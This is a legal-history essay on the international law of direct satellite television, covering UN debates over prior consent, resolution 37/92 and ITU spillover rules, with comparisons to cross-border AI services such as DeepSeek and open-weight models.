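# Cross-border AI deployment and the law of international satellite broadcasting

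## What do satellite television and AI services have in common as a legal problem?

International law on satellite broadcasting deals with television and radio that one country sends into another from space. Governments argued over this law at the United Nations from the 1960s to the 1980s, mainly about whether the receiving country had to consent first. Artificial intelligence now raises a related question, because people in most countries use AI services that companies run from abroad.

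One satellite case and one AI case show the problem. In December 1990 Hong Kong gave HutchVision, a company in the Hutchison group, a twelve-year licence to send television signals to the satellite AsiaSat-1. According to *Urgent Business*, a study of freedom of expression in Hong Kong, the licence barred the company from broadcasting in Cantonese for three years, to protect two local stations. The service, STAR TV, began in 1991, and dishes could pick it up from northern China to Indonesia and from Japan to Pakistan. TIME counted 38 countries and about half a million households within its reach that year. China banned reception. Malaysia announced a ban on private dishes to keep out "undesirable values", and a committee of the Indian government made a similar complaint.

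When a person in Vilnius types a question into DeepSeek's chatbot, it goes to the Chinese company's servers, where the model generates a reply and sends it back. According to DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* as of July 2024, the company stores the personal information it collects on servers in China. In early 2025, Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate warned residents that institutions in a third country might gain access to their data, and raised the matter with its counterparts elsewhere in Europe. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reported that the company also trained its model on what people typed, and that in the United States users are ultimately responsible for protecting such data.

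In both cases, a government has to deal with a service that comes from outside its territory. Its law applies to the viewers or users, but the company and its equipment are under another government's law. The sending state is the one from which a company provides the service, or which authorises it, and the receiving state is the one where people receive it.

### How a satellite reaches a home

In direct satellite broadcasting, a satellite sends television or radio straight to viewers' own dishes, without a ground station in the receiving country relaying it. The satellite usually sits in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where it circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once. It therefore stays above the same spot, and a dish on a balcony can stay pointed at it.

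The broadcaster's ground station, or uplink, encodes the programme and transmits it to the satellite. A transponder on board shifts the signal to another frequency, amplifies it and sends it back down. The viewer's dish, typically 45 to 90 centimetres across, gathers enough of the signal for a set-top box to recover the picture. The engineers' association IEEE explains in *Satellite broadcasting* that one uplink serves any number of dishes in the area the satellite covers.

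Early communications satellites were too weak to broadcast directly to homes. Only large ground stations could pick up their signals and pass the programmes on by cable or ordinary transmitter, and the receiving government could license or close those stations. By 1980 engineers had built satellites strong enough to reach a home antenna three feet wide and costing $200 to $300, as McGill University's Centre for Research of Air and Space Law told the Canadian government in *Analysis of the Legal Regime for the Establishment of Guiding Principles* (1980). Broadcasts could now bypass the ground stations that governments could control. Hagelin's *Prior Consent or the Free Flow of Information* (1981) contrasted direct broadcasts with letters and telephone calls, which enter a country through national gateways.

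A satellite's footprint is the area it can serve. Intelsat (2020), a satellite operator, puts the maximum at about 40 percent of the Earth's surface, while IEEE's *Satellite Communications* gives roughly a third. The figures differ because the area depends on how high above the horizon the satellite must be. A satellite at distance r from the Earth's centre has a line of sight to a share ½(1 − R/r) of the surface, where R is the Earth's radius. With R at 6,378 kilometres and r at 42,164, the share is 42 percent. At the edge of this area, though, the satellite is on the horizon, behind trees and buildings. If the satellite must be at least ten degrees above the horizon, the share drops to about 34 percent.

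Satellite operators seldom want to cover the whole area visible from the satellite. They can concentrate the power on a continent, a country or a smaller region, but they cannot make the beam follow a border. A beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the satellite's antenna. At 12 gigahertz, a frequency used for satellite television, the wavelength is 2.5 centimetres, so a two-metre antenna produces a beam just under 0.9 degrees wide. Directly below the satellite, that beam covers a circle about 550 kilometres across, and it stretches further at higher latitudes, where it strikes the ground at a slant. Luxembourg measures only 82 kilometres from north to south, so a beam of this width aimed at it would also reach neighbouring countries.

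The signal continues past the edge of the circle, which only marks where it has fallen to half strength. A viewer there can make up the loss with a dish of twice the area, 85 centimetres across instead of 60. Physics makes some spillover, the part of a signal that reaches a country it is not meant for, unavoidable. But much foreign reception is intended. STAR TV depended on advertising and wanted its audience across Asia. Price (2002), in *Satellite Broadcasting as Trade Routes in the Sky*, observed that an orbital position gains value from the size and wealth of the population below it. In 1996 the American company MCI agreed to pay $682 million for a position from which one satellite could reach the whole continental United States.

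### Sovereignty and the right to receive information

Sovereignty, in international law, is a state's exclusive authority over the people, things and activities inside its borders, including the power to regulate broadcasting and telecommunications. Each state must also respect the territory of others. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, holding that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission.

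A companion rule, non-intervention, protects a state's internal choices as well as its territory. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the court held that a state breaks this rule when it uses coercion on matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political or cultural system. Most television would be hard to fit under that test, since viewers can switch it off. Early Soviet radio broadcasts that urged Romanians to revolt, which the McGill researchers mention, come much closer.

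A government's wish to control what comes into its country conflicts with the right of individuals to receive it. In Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), the UN General Assembly proclaimed that everyone is free to look for information and ideas, to receive them and to pass them on, in any medium and "regardless of frontiers". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that took effect in 1976, also includes this right in its Article 19 and repeats the phrase "regardless of frontiers". On a plain reading, a government may not object to a programme merely because it comes from abroad.

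The third paragraph of the Covenant's article allows a state to restrict the right only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The next article obliges states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The list of permitted aims does not include protecting national culture or the income of local broadcasters. A government can therefore justify blocking pornography more easily than blocking foreign drama to preserve a national way of life, although many governments worried at least as much about the drama. The treaty binds only states that have joined it, and each owes these duties to people in its own territory and under its jurisdiction. When STAR TV began, India had joined, but China and Malaysia had not.

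Lawyers of the period called the two positions prior consent and free flow of information. Prior consent means that a service aimed at another country needs that country's agreement first. Free flow of information means that people may seek, receive and impart information across borders without government permission. The McGill researchers considered the clash between these principles the most serious legal problem that the new satellites raised. Few governments wholly supported one principle. The United States, the chief advocate of free flow, once complained to Canada that television programmes from Toronto were morally objectionable to viewers around Buffalo. In 1971 it insisted that a Canadian satellite company needed American consent for its planned activities in the United States.

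### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

A state may be legally justified in objecting to a foreign service and still be unable to act against it. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make laws covering certain conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel obedience through police, inspectors, seizures or fines.

The Lotus case of 1927 arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but that international law leaves states broad freedom to apply their own laws to people and acts abroad. Under later practice, a state needs some connection to the person or conduct: the person is a national, part of the conduct happens at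 home, the conduct has substantial effects there, or it threatens the state's security.

Canada in 1980 illustrates the difference between extending a law to foreign broadcasters and enforcing it abroad. Its television regulations prohibited obscene language, abusive comment on race or religion, and false news. The McGill researchers concluded that these rules did not, in principle, cover a foreign satellite station, because the station was outside the Canadian regulator's jurisdiction. Parliament could have rewritten the rules to cover foreign stations with Canadian audiences, but a Canadian inspector still could not have entered a foreign uplink station and turned off the transmitter.

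A receiving state can enforce its rules only within its own territory. *Asian Governments Losing Battle Against Satellite TV* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that Singapore prohibited people from owning satellite dishes or selling them except for export, and that the only known dish outside government control that could receive foreign programmes was on the roof of the American embassy. Lithuania was in a similar position with DeepSeek. The European Union's data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union, but Lithuanian officials have no authority to enter a data centre in China. The State Data Protection Inspectorate (SDPI) instead advised Lithuanian residents.

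The sending state can enforce orders against the provider, and those orders can affect users in other countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported that the company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide.

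### The UN bodies, and what their texts are worth

Four international bodies dealt with satellite broadcasting. The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can discuss almost any subject and make recommendations, but it cannot legislate for its members. A smaller group of states, the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), drafts the Assembly's texts on space. COPUOS works by consensus, so a few determined objectors can delay a draft for years. One of its subcommittees recommended a study of direct satellite broadcasting in 1964, and a working group on the subject followed in 1968. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, addressed the cultural side and issued a declaration of guiding principles on satellite broadcasting in 1972.

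The fourth body is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which began in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union and coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its Radio Regulations bind member states with the force of a treaty, as Hagelin notes. They cover signals but not the content of programmes. The McGill researchers wrote that the ITU did not want to become a political forum and left content to COPUOS. Binding law therefore governed a broadcaster's frequency, but the diplomats responsible for programme content had not yet agreed on any rules.

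A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, even when every state votes for it, except on internal UN matters such as the budget. In the late 1970s, according to United Nations records, the legal subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee (COPUOS) had draft principles on satellite television and a draft treaty on the moon on the same agenda. The moon draft became a treaty that opened for signature in 1979 and binds the small number of states that joined it, while the television draft became a General Assembly resolution, the *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), which is not binding by itself.

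If states follow a resolution consistently over a long period because they regard it as obligatory, its content may still become customary law, which binds states without any signature. The McGill researchers accepted this but were wary of claims that skipped those conditions. They quoted a claim that every UN member counts as a signatory to the Universal Declaration, itself an Assembly resolution, and wondered why the American government was then asking its Senate to ratify human rights treaties. Their objection had some force, because the United States did not ratify the Covenant until 1992. Throughout the satellite debate, the leading defender of free flow had not accepted the treaty that made Article 19 binding.

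### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a foreign provider remains involved in an AI service depends on how it releases the model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet, through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider can monitor use, alter the model, refuse a customer or withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

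Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Downloaders can adapt it to their own language or trade, and can also remove its safeguards. Websites that distribute the files can delete them, but no one can recall the copies already made. At the beginning of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

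DeepSeek runs its chatbot as a hosted service, but it has also published the weights of its R1 model. A Lithuanian university that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines sends no questions to China, and DeepSeek cannot switch that copy off.

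## Did the United Nations decide that satellite television needs the receiving state's consent?

Most UN members voted for something very close to a consent rule. On 10 December 1982, after sixteen years of negotiations, the General Assembly adopted a set of principles on satellite television by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under these principles, a state that plans a television service for another country must notify that country, consult it on request, and start the service only "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements". But the principles are not binding and do not contain the word "consent", and every Western country that was preparing a television satellite voted against them or abstained.

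### A proposed ban, a working group and a Soviet treaty

In 1966 COPUOS, the UN's outer space committee, was negotiating what became the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed that the treaty prohibit direct satellite television until states had reached a special agreement on it. Malanczuk (1984), in *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen*, lists the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil, India, Mexico and France as supporters of the proposal. The United States and Britain opposed the ban, and the committee left it out. The finished treaty neither authorises nor prohibits direct satellite television.

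In 1967 France, supported by the Soviet Union and Egypt, asked the committee to draft separate legal rules because it thought the ITU's technical regulations were insufficient. Canada and Sweden then proposed a working group, which the General Assembly approved in 1968. The group met three times between February 1969 and May 1970, and the Secretary-General summarised its findings in the United Nations' *Human Rights and Scientific and Technological Developments* (1973). Its members expected satellites to reach shared village receivers by the mid-1970s. They thought satellites might also reach home sets with extra equipment at about the same time, but in 1970 they knew of no project to build a service for individual homes.

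The group also doubted that states could agree on a code for programme content, because their standards on obscenity, violence and libel differed so much. Its members disagreed about whether to write general principles. Some wanted principles in place before the satellites arrived, while others thought it was too early and feared that rules would discourage cooperation.

The Soviet Union, which favoured early rules, gave the working group a list of model principles in 1970 and sent the General Assembly a complete draft convention in August 1972. *DBS Under FCC and International Regulation* (Larsen, Feitshans and colleagues, 1984) sets out the draft's terms. Under Article V, a state could broadcast television by satellite to another country only with that country's express consent. Article IV banned certain content, including war propaganda, racial hatred and anything "immoral or instigating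 in nature". Article VI listed six kinds of illegal broadcast, including programmes that promoted pornography or narcotics, misinformed the public, or undermined the local culture, way of life or language. It also made the sending state liable for illegal broadcasts, including any that lacked consent. Article VII extended that responsibility to everything broadcast from the state's territory, whether by a government or a private company.

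Article IX, the most drastic provision, allowed a receiving state to use the means at its disposal against illegal broadcasts. As Malanczuk points out, the article applied in outer space as well as at home, so it would have justified jamming a foreign satellite from orbit or even destroying it. Soviet diplomats later indicated that they meant only lawful measures, and in 1974 they put that limit into a revised draft.

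The General Assembly took up the Soviet proposal in the autumn of 1972. Western delegations softened the accompanying resolution, which asked COPUOS to work out principles "with a view to concluding an international agreement or agreements". This wording committed nobody to a treaty or to the Soviet text. The Assembly passed it as resolution 2916 on 9 November by 102 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 7 abstentions.

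Merckel (1974), in *The Direct Broadcast Satellite*, suggested a commercial reason for the American vote. The United States had invested heavily in Intelsat, then a consortium of governments that ran the global satellite network, and may have feared that UN principles would conflict with Intelsat's policies. The American company COMSAT had held about sixty percent of the votes in Intelsat, and held up to forty percent after 1973. The commercial motive is Merckel's inference, and it is compatible with the free speech arguments that American delegates made in public, since the same rule could threaten both free speech and American commercial interests.

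### UNESCO's declaration

Six days after resolution 2916, UNESCO's General Conference adopted its own declaration on satellite broadcasting, by 55 votes to 7 with 22 abstentions. Members of COPUOS had complained that UNESCO gave them no proper chance to comment. The declaration's full title includes the phrase "the Free Flow of Information", but under Article IX it is "necessary" that states, taking freedom of information into account, "reach or promote prior agreements" on direct broadcasts to other countries' populations.

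The verb "promote" allows for a state that tries to reach an agreement and fails. The declaration makes no such allowance for advertising, whose transmission "shall be subject to specific agreement" between the two countries. Every country also has the right to decide the content of educational programmes broadcast by satellite to its people. News has to be accurate and identify who is responsible for it, and cultural programmes should respect the distinctive character of each culture. Larsen and colleagues describe this as a sliding scale, and attribute the strictness on advertising to poorer countries' worry that Western commercials would create tastes their economies could not satisfy.

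The United States opposed the declaration. Christol (1981), in *Telecommunications, Outer Space, and the New International Information Order (NIIO)*, reports that it objected to the lack of useful definitions, the negative general approach to direct broadcasting, and the requirement of prior consent. The declaration did require prior consent, and a 1978 book on the UN debate, which Larsen and colleagues quote, called it a "ringing affirmation" of prior consent. But more than a third of the countries that took part in the vote had withheld their support, and a UNESCO declaration is no more binding than a resolution of the Assembly.

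### Three positions by the mid-1970s

By 1974 the committee had competing drafts. In its revised text, the Soviet Union proposed principles instead of a convention, though they would still be legally binding. It kept the consent requirement and shortened the list of forbidden programmes. Argentina submitted its own draft convention. Canada and Sweden proposed that a sending state obtain agreement in advance and that receiving countries take part in making the programmes, without any international code on content.

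The United States also submitted draft principles in 1974. According to Hagelin, it argued that states should respect one another's traditions and sensibilities through decentralised private arrangements, with no role for public international authorities. In 1975 it added a procedure under which a broadcasting state would formally notify the states in the likely reception area, consult them fully if they asked, and make good-faith efforts to settle their objections. American delegates said explicitly that this gave no state "a right" to prohibit a broadcast.

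In 1977 the Soviet Union offered to drop its demand for content rules if the other states accepted prior consent. This was a small concession, because a government that can refuse a whole service does not need a list of forbidden programmes. Malanczuk suspects that Soviet diplomats had made both demands so that they could bargain one away. The Western states that opposed consent rejected the offer.

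That same year an ITU conference assigned satellite television channels to individual countries outside the Americas. Britain, supported by the United States and West Germany, then argued that the UN could stop drafting because the ITU's technical rules already prevented a state from aiming television at another country without its agreement. Most delegations answered that technical rules could not settle a political question, and the committee continued drafting.

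### The arguments for and against consent

The opposing sides were closer in practice than their speeches suggested. Christol, who defended the American view, accepted that a state was entitled to prevent reception on its own territory, and the United States was willing to notify and consult. The two sides disagreed about what should happen if consultation failed. A consent rule would prevent the broadcast from beginning, whereas the American procedure would allow it and leave the receiving government to stop its own citizens from watching.

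The Soviet Union and its allies based their case on sovereignty and non-intervention. Bulgaria's delegate argued in November 1982 that only a state's own authorities can give legal force to rules in its territory, so no other state may carry out an activity there, such as direct television broadcasting, without its explicit consent. East Germany went further and objected to spillover that the broadcaster intended for viewers in the neighbouring country.

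Bulgaria's argument is weak where it claims that a broadcaster acts in the country where people watch. The broadcaster's uplink is in its own country and its satellite is in space, where the Outer Space Treaty allows all states to operate. Christol replied on this basis that sovereignty lets one state send and the other block reception, and that neither right outranks the other. The non-intervention rule would not have fixed this weakness, given the coercion test in the later Nicaragua case. War propaganda was a separate matter, which the General Assembly had condemned in 1947, and the Outer Space Treaty's preamble extends that condemnation to space.

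The socialist governments also had a political motive for supporting a consent rule. Malanczuk observes that controlling information seemed essential to their survival. A consent rule would have let them qualify the promises on individual freedom of information they had made in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. A Soviet delegate answered a Belgian speech on the free flow of information by asking whose flow it would be, and whether sex, violence and slander would pollute it.

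The developing countries had a better case, because it did not depend on treating a television signal as an invasion. Many had been independent for less than two decades and were trying to form a national identity out of several languages and peoples. They feared that a few foreign broadcasters would dominate their screens before they could afford their own stations. According to UNESCO figures for 1978, which Larsen and colleagues reproduce, developing countries had 70 percent of the world's population but 5 percent of its television transmitters and 12 percent of its receivers. Governments also worried that advertising and pictures of Western comfort would raise expectations they could not meet.

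Brazil brought a practical version of this argument to the UN in 1972. It wanted every satellite transmission to pass first through a relay station controlled by the receiving government, and an international organisation to supervise the content. Brazilian officials cited political propaganda and the damage that foreign advertising might do to the country's commercial interests.

Ecuador's delegate tried to reconcile consent with freedom of information in the General Assembly in December 1982. He said that this freedom implies choice, participation and consultation, and that it could not mean a right "to saturate a captive subjacent population", meaning the people living beneath the satellite, whose only choice would be to switch off.

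People who can switch off are not captive, and a consent rule would have given the choice to the government instead of the viewer. Malanczuk thinks that arguments like the one about captive audiences turn freedom of information into its opposite and use it to justify censorship. He adds that many governments in the developing world depended on controlling the news, much as the socialist ones did. West Germany answered that countries with a weak voice needed transmitters, training and access to technology, which restrictions on others would not provide.

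Still, the imbalance was real, and the countries that dismissed it had little to fear from it. Hagelin reports that a panel of the American Society of International Law made this point in 1975, finding that the United States gave too little weight to cultural diversity and to other nations' wish to shape their own television. Americans had a strong domestic industry, a lead in satellite technology, and a language and culture that foreign programmes rarely penetrated. India's experience also supported requiring consent. In the mid-1970s, under an agreement between the two governments, India used an American satellite to bring lessons on farming, family planning and teaching to nearly 5,000 villages.

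Canada, Sweden and France took a middle position, somewhat closer to that of the developing countries. Canada received more foreign television than almost any other country and feared being swamped by US broadcasts, while Sweden was sympathetic to poorer countries' concerns. France had supported a consent rule since 1966. But none of the three wanted an international code on content, and France refused to accept that a government is internationally responsible for what its broadcasters say.

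The same American panel criticised the Canadian and Swedish plan because it set no limit on a government's reasons for refusing consent and seemed to allow refusal programme by programme. That would amount to censorship in advance, and no company would pay for a satellite without knowing whether it could reach its audience. These defects were serious, but a drafter could have repaired them. In 1980 McGill University's Centre for Research of Air and Space Law suggested that Canada combine a flexible consent clause with compulsory settlement of disputes, so that a government's refusal would not automatically be final.

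The United States relied on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration and on the First Amendment to its constitution, which prohibits laws that abridge freedom of speech. After the committee vote in 1982, its delegate said that a duty to obtain a foreign government's consent "would violate our own obligations toward both the broadcasters and the intended audience". American officials also raised practical objections, arguing that nobody had enough experience of satellite television to regulate it, that political restrictions would slow the technology down, that the ITU's rules were adequate, and that the Senate might reject a treaty that limited speech.

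Hagelin, an American law professor, thought his government was demanding an absolute freedom abroad that it did not practise at home. American broadcasters needed a federal licence, and the fairness doctrine of the time required them to cover important public issues and present contrasting views on them. These rules are good evidence against the claim that American law left broadcasting unregulated. They weaken the constitutional argument less, because a licence from one's own government, subject to review in one's own courts, is different from a foreign government's veto.

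West Germany's constitution protected the freedom to inform oneself, and in 1973 its Constitutional Court had ruled on the treaty between the two German states. West German delegates told the UN that, because of that judgment, they could not accept a rule that would let East Germany restrict satellite television from the West as it pleased. Yet at the 1977 ITU conference, West Germany had refused to let Luxembourg have a larger area for its own satellite service. Britain, Japan, Italy and Belgium also opposed prior consent and would accept notice and consultation at most. They all worried that a rule for satellites would become a model for radio, news agencies and other media.

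### How the committee lost its consensus

By 1978 COPUOS had a draft of twelve principles with the disputed passages in brackets. In 1979 Canada and Sweden produced a "clean text" without brackets, but it did not settle the disputes. In April 1981 Canada and Brazil presented another paper on behalf of twelve states, and the number soon rose to sixteen. Nearly all the sponsors were developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Iraq, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. Romania was the only sponsor from the Soviet bloc.

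The sponsors removed the two sections that Western states disliked most, on programme content and on unlawful broadcasts. They kept the provisions that states are responsible for broadcasters under their jurisdiction and that agreements are needed before a service begins. The Soviet delegation had not got everything it wanted but called the paper extremely useful. The United States and Britain complained that it misrepresented the talks. Apart from its preamble, the paper was in substance what the Assembly adopted a year and a half later.

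Two attempts at a compromise came close. In 1981 Sweden circulated an alternative that made states responsible for broadcasts only "to the extent required by international law" and used "should" in the clause on agreements, where the sponsors had written "shall". In 1982 Greece proposed keeping "shall" but adding that agreements were necessary "as required only by international law and in accordance with these principles". Governments could read this clause as requiring consent or as requiring nothing, depending on whether they believed existing law required consent. Even the American delegation hinted that this might resolve the dispute. Malanczuk reports that the proposal failed because the West German delegates had instructions not to accept any version of prior consent.

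By October the sponsors had decided to force a vote because they expected the first commercial satellites soon and did not want to wait for another round of talks. On 9 November the Swedish chairman of the working group, Danielson, submitted a last draft based on the Swedish paper. West Germany now told its delegates to go along with the other Western states, but the developing and socialist countries refused, and the talks collapsed on 18 November. Four days later the Special Political Committee of the General Assembly approved the sponsors' text by 88 votes to 15, with 11 abstentions. Canada had withdrawn its sponsorship in protest at the break with consensus. Iran, recorded as abstaining, later said it had meant to vote in favour.

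The thirteen states that voted against the text in the full Assembly were the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway, Iceland and Israel. No socialist state opposed it or abstained, and Lebanon, Malawi and Morocco were the only developing countries to abstain.

The vote count is a poor guide to opinion on consent itself. Many of the Western abstainers objected mainly to the procedure. France had voted no in committee for that reason, while expressing appreciation of the text. It then abstained in the Assembly, explaining that it could have accepted the principles with a reservation about state responsibility. Sweden objected to the procedure and also to the substance, because applying some of the principles would have violated its constitutional guarantee of media independence. Turkey voted in favour but declared that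 states must apply the principles consistently with freedom of information. If France and Canada had voted on consent alone, the majority would probably have been larger.

### What the 1982 text requires

Under paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's resolution 37/92, satellite television should be compatible with the sovereign rights of states, including non-intervention, "as well as" with everyone's right to seek, receive and impart information. Malanczuk reads the word order as a ranking, with sovereignty first and the individual last. Larsen and colleagues give the two equal weight, which fits the grammar better. But paragraph 2 also calls for "due respect to the political and cultural integrity of States", and it has no matching phrase for the viewer.

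Paragraph 5 gives every state an equal right to broadcast television by satellite and to authorise companies to do so. On its own, this would favour the American side. It also provides for access to the technology, but "on terms mutually agreed by all concerned", so a developing country cannot claim it as a right.

Under paragraph 8, states should bear international responsibility for satellite television under their jurisdiction and for its conformity with the principles. The Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for the space activities of their companies, but responsibility for conformity with the principles is new. Because the principles include respect for cultural integrity, a receiving state could argue that the United States is responsible for the cultural effect of a private American channel. France and Sweden rejected this extension and accepted responsibility only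 to the extent the treaty requires.

Paragraphs 1 to 12 usually use "should" for what states ought to do, including on the individual's right to information. The paragraphs from 13 onwards, which cover the receiving government's right to be asked, use "shall". A state that intends to establish or authorise an international service "shall without delay notify" the proposed receiving states and "shall promptly enter into consultation" with any that ask. Under paragraph 14 the service "shall only be established" after this has happened, and on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements that conform to the ITU's instruments and to the principles. The word "shall" cannot make a recommendation binding, but it does show which part the sponsors wanted to see in a treaty.

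There are several ways to argue that "agreements and/or arrangements" do not amount to consent. An "arrangement" can be informal, and Larsen and colleagues found the final text "surprisingly moderate" for this reason. The paragraph also does not name the parties. The committee's 1978 draft had specified agreements between the broadcasting and receiving states, or between broadcasters that those states had authorised. Without those words, a sending state might claim that a contract with a local cable company is enough. It might also claim that the reference to the ITU means only the usual coordination of frequencies.

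On balance, the consent reading is stronger. Paragraph 13 already covers notice and consultation, so the agreement required by paragraph 14 must add something, and a state can't make an agreement without another willing state. If paragraph 14 concerned only frequencies, it would be unnecessary, because the ITU's rules apply anyway. The drafting history also supports the consent reading. The majority accepted neither Sweden's "should" nor the Greek formula, each of which would have made the clause weaker than a veto. Malanczuk concludes that the paragraph makes broadcasting depend on the receiving state's prior consent without using the term, and the New York Times reported that the Assembly had endorsed a right to veto foreign satellite television.

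The principles place no conditions on the veto. They set no deadline for an answer, list no legitimate grounds for refusal, and refer disputes to whatever peaceful procedures the parties have agreed on. Their passages on human rights apply to "activities in the field" of broadcasting, meaning the sender's activities. Paragraph 14 does not require a government that refuses a television service to meet a test like the one in Article 19 of the Covenant, which parties to that treaty must meet when they block a newspaper.

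Paragraph 15 excludes "unavoidable overspill" from this system and leaves it exclusively to the ITU. If every accidental signal required consent, any small neighbour could block a country's domestic television. The ITU's regulations already required broadcasters to use all available technical means to reduce radiation over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries agreed otherwise, and allowed the overspill that remained.

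This exception had a loophole. Engineers can determine how much spillover is unavoidable, but the ITU's rules, as Malanczuk reads them, apply regardless of whether the broadcaster also wants the foreign audience. A company could therefore use a satellite licensed for a small country and fill its schedule with programmes and advertisements for the larger country next door. East Germany had already objected to intentional spillover. The loophole grew in Western Europe as receiving equipment improved, and in 1983 the European Commission expected that national satellites could have more potential viewers outside their intended areas than inside them.

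### What the resolution is worth

The General Assembly recalls the importance of concluding an international agreement in the preamble to resolution 37/92, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the resolution itself created one. Larsen and colleagues expected a convention to come next, centred on the duty to consult and to reach agreements, but no such convention followed.

The opposition was also too important for the principles to become customary law. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a new customary rule needs the participation of the states whose interests it specially affects, and for satellite television those included the countries with the satellites. The Soviet Union had voted in favour, but the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Luxembourg had voted against. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court found that Assembly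 resolutions that drew many negative votes and abstentions had not proved that states accepted a legal rule. Both cases concerned other subjects, but their reasoning applies closely to the 1982 vote.

Malanczuk had reached the same result in 1984. He wrote that the resolution could not compare in effect with the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which all members had accepted, because an important group of states withheld its support. But he considered it a harmful political precedent. The sponsors' 1981 paper had included a sentence limiting the principles to satellite television because of its unique characteristics. That sentence disappeared with the old preamble, so a government could more easily invoke the principles against radio or any other medium. Most later space lawyers have agreed with him that the consent rule is not binding. COPUOS returned to consensus, and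 the UN adopted its next three sets of space principles, in 1986, 1992 and 1996, without a vote. The television principles remain the only set the Assembly adopted over some members' objections.

The Soviet Union apparently intended to rely on the resolution. According to Malanczuk, it held that the resolution gave the majority that adopted it a legal basis for measures against unauthorised foreign broadcasts, provided that national law allowed those measures. He rejects this view because a non-binding text cannot expand what a state may lawfully do to others. No international court has applied the resolution, and it is hard to find a government that has based a formal claim against a particular broadcaster on it.

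STAR TV would have been an obvious occasion to invoke the principles. Britain, which had voted against them, was still responsible for Hong Kong's foreign relations when the station began. India, which had sponsored them, was in the satellite's footprint. The sponsors had written paragraphs 13 and 14 for services like STAR TV, which was intended for an audience across Asia. But states don't need a UN resolution to impose bans like those in China and Malaysia on their own territory.

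## What did the ITU's radio rules settle?

The ITU's rules settled which country could broadcast television from which orbital position and on which channels. In the main frequency band reserved for satellite television, a service deliberately aimed at another country also needed that country's agreement. Unlike the General Assembly's 1982 principles, these rules were binding. But most international television later used frequencies the rules did not cover.

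### The rule of 1971

Governments adopted the first rule at an ITU conference in Geneva in 1971, a year before the Soviet Union sent its draft convention to the UN. The rule entered the Radio Regulations as No. 428A, became No. 6222 after a revision in 1979, and is now No. 23.13. The original text, quoted by Malanczuk, requires designers of a broadcasting satellite to use all available technical means to reduce its radiation over other countries "to the maximum extent practicable", unless there is already an agreement with those countries.

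The text does not name who must do this, but the Radio Regulations are a treaty, so the duty falls on states. In practice it falls on the notifying administration, the national authority that registers a satellite system with the ITU and is responsible for it. The duty applies to private broadcasters through their licences. *Direct Broadcasting via Satellite and a New Information Order* (Jakhu, 1981) cites another regulation that forbids companies and individuals to operate a transmitter without a government licence, and a government can write the limits into that licence.

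The technical means include a larger antenna, which produces a narrower beam; an oval beam, which fits the country better than a circular one; and more accurate aim. Engineers also had their own reasons to use them. Doyle (1981), in *International Satellite Communications and the New Information Order*, explains that a narrow beam saves power, which is scarce on a satellite, and keeps the picture quality even. The rule was therefore a small burden for a broadcaster that wanted only a domestic audience, but it mattered to a company that hoped to earn money from viewers in neighboring countries.

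The word "practicable" allowed a government to consider cost and engineering, and the rule gave no figure for an acceptable amount of radiation. The ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2020) instead require reduction "to the maximum". That edition marks the provisions that conferences have changed since 1995, and No. 23.13 is unmarked, so the stricter wording dates from 1995 at the latest. The stricter wording makes expense a weaker excuse, but the duty still extends only to technical means that are "available".

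A state that has done all this has complied, even if some of its signal still crosses the border. It does not need its neighbour's permission for this spillover, because the neighbour's agreement only releases it from the duty to reduce radiation. One German author argued in 1983 that even unavoidable spillover required the neighbour's consent, but Malanczuk rejects this as a mistake.

A state that points its beam at another country has plainly not reduced its radiation there as far as it could, so it breaks the rule unless that country has agreed. For deliberate foreign beams, the rule therefore has much the same effect as a requirement of prior consent.

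In 1971 the ITU treated satellite television like ordinary television rather than like short-wave radio, a distinction it already made. Under an older ITU rule, which is still in force, ordinary television transmitters should in principle use no more power than they need to provide a good national service within their country's borders. The rule exempts short-wave radio, which governments had long used to reach foreign listeners.

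### Why developing countries opposed first come, first served

No. 428A limited where a satellite could send its signal, but it did not reserve a place in orbit for anyone. Under the ITU's ordinary procedure, a government that registers a frequency and an orbital position early gets protection from interference, and later applicants must design their systems around the earlier one. A country that did not expect to launch its first satellite for twenty years could find the best positions taken.

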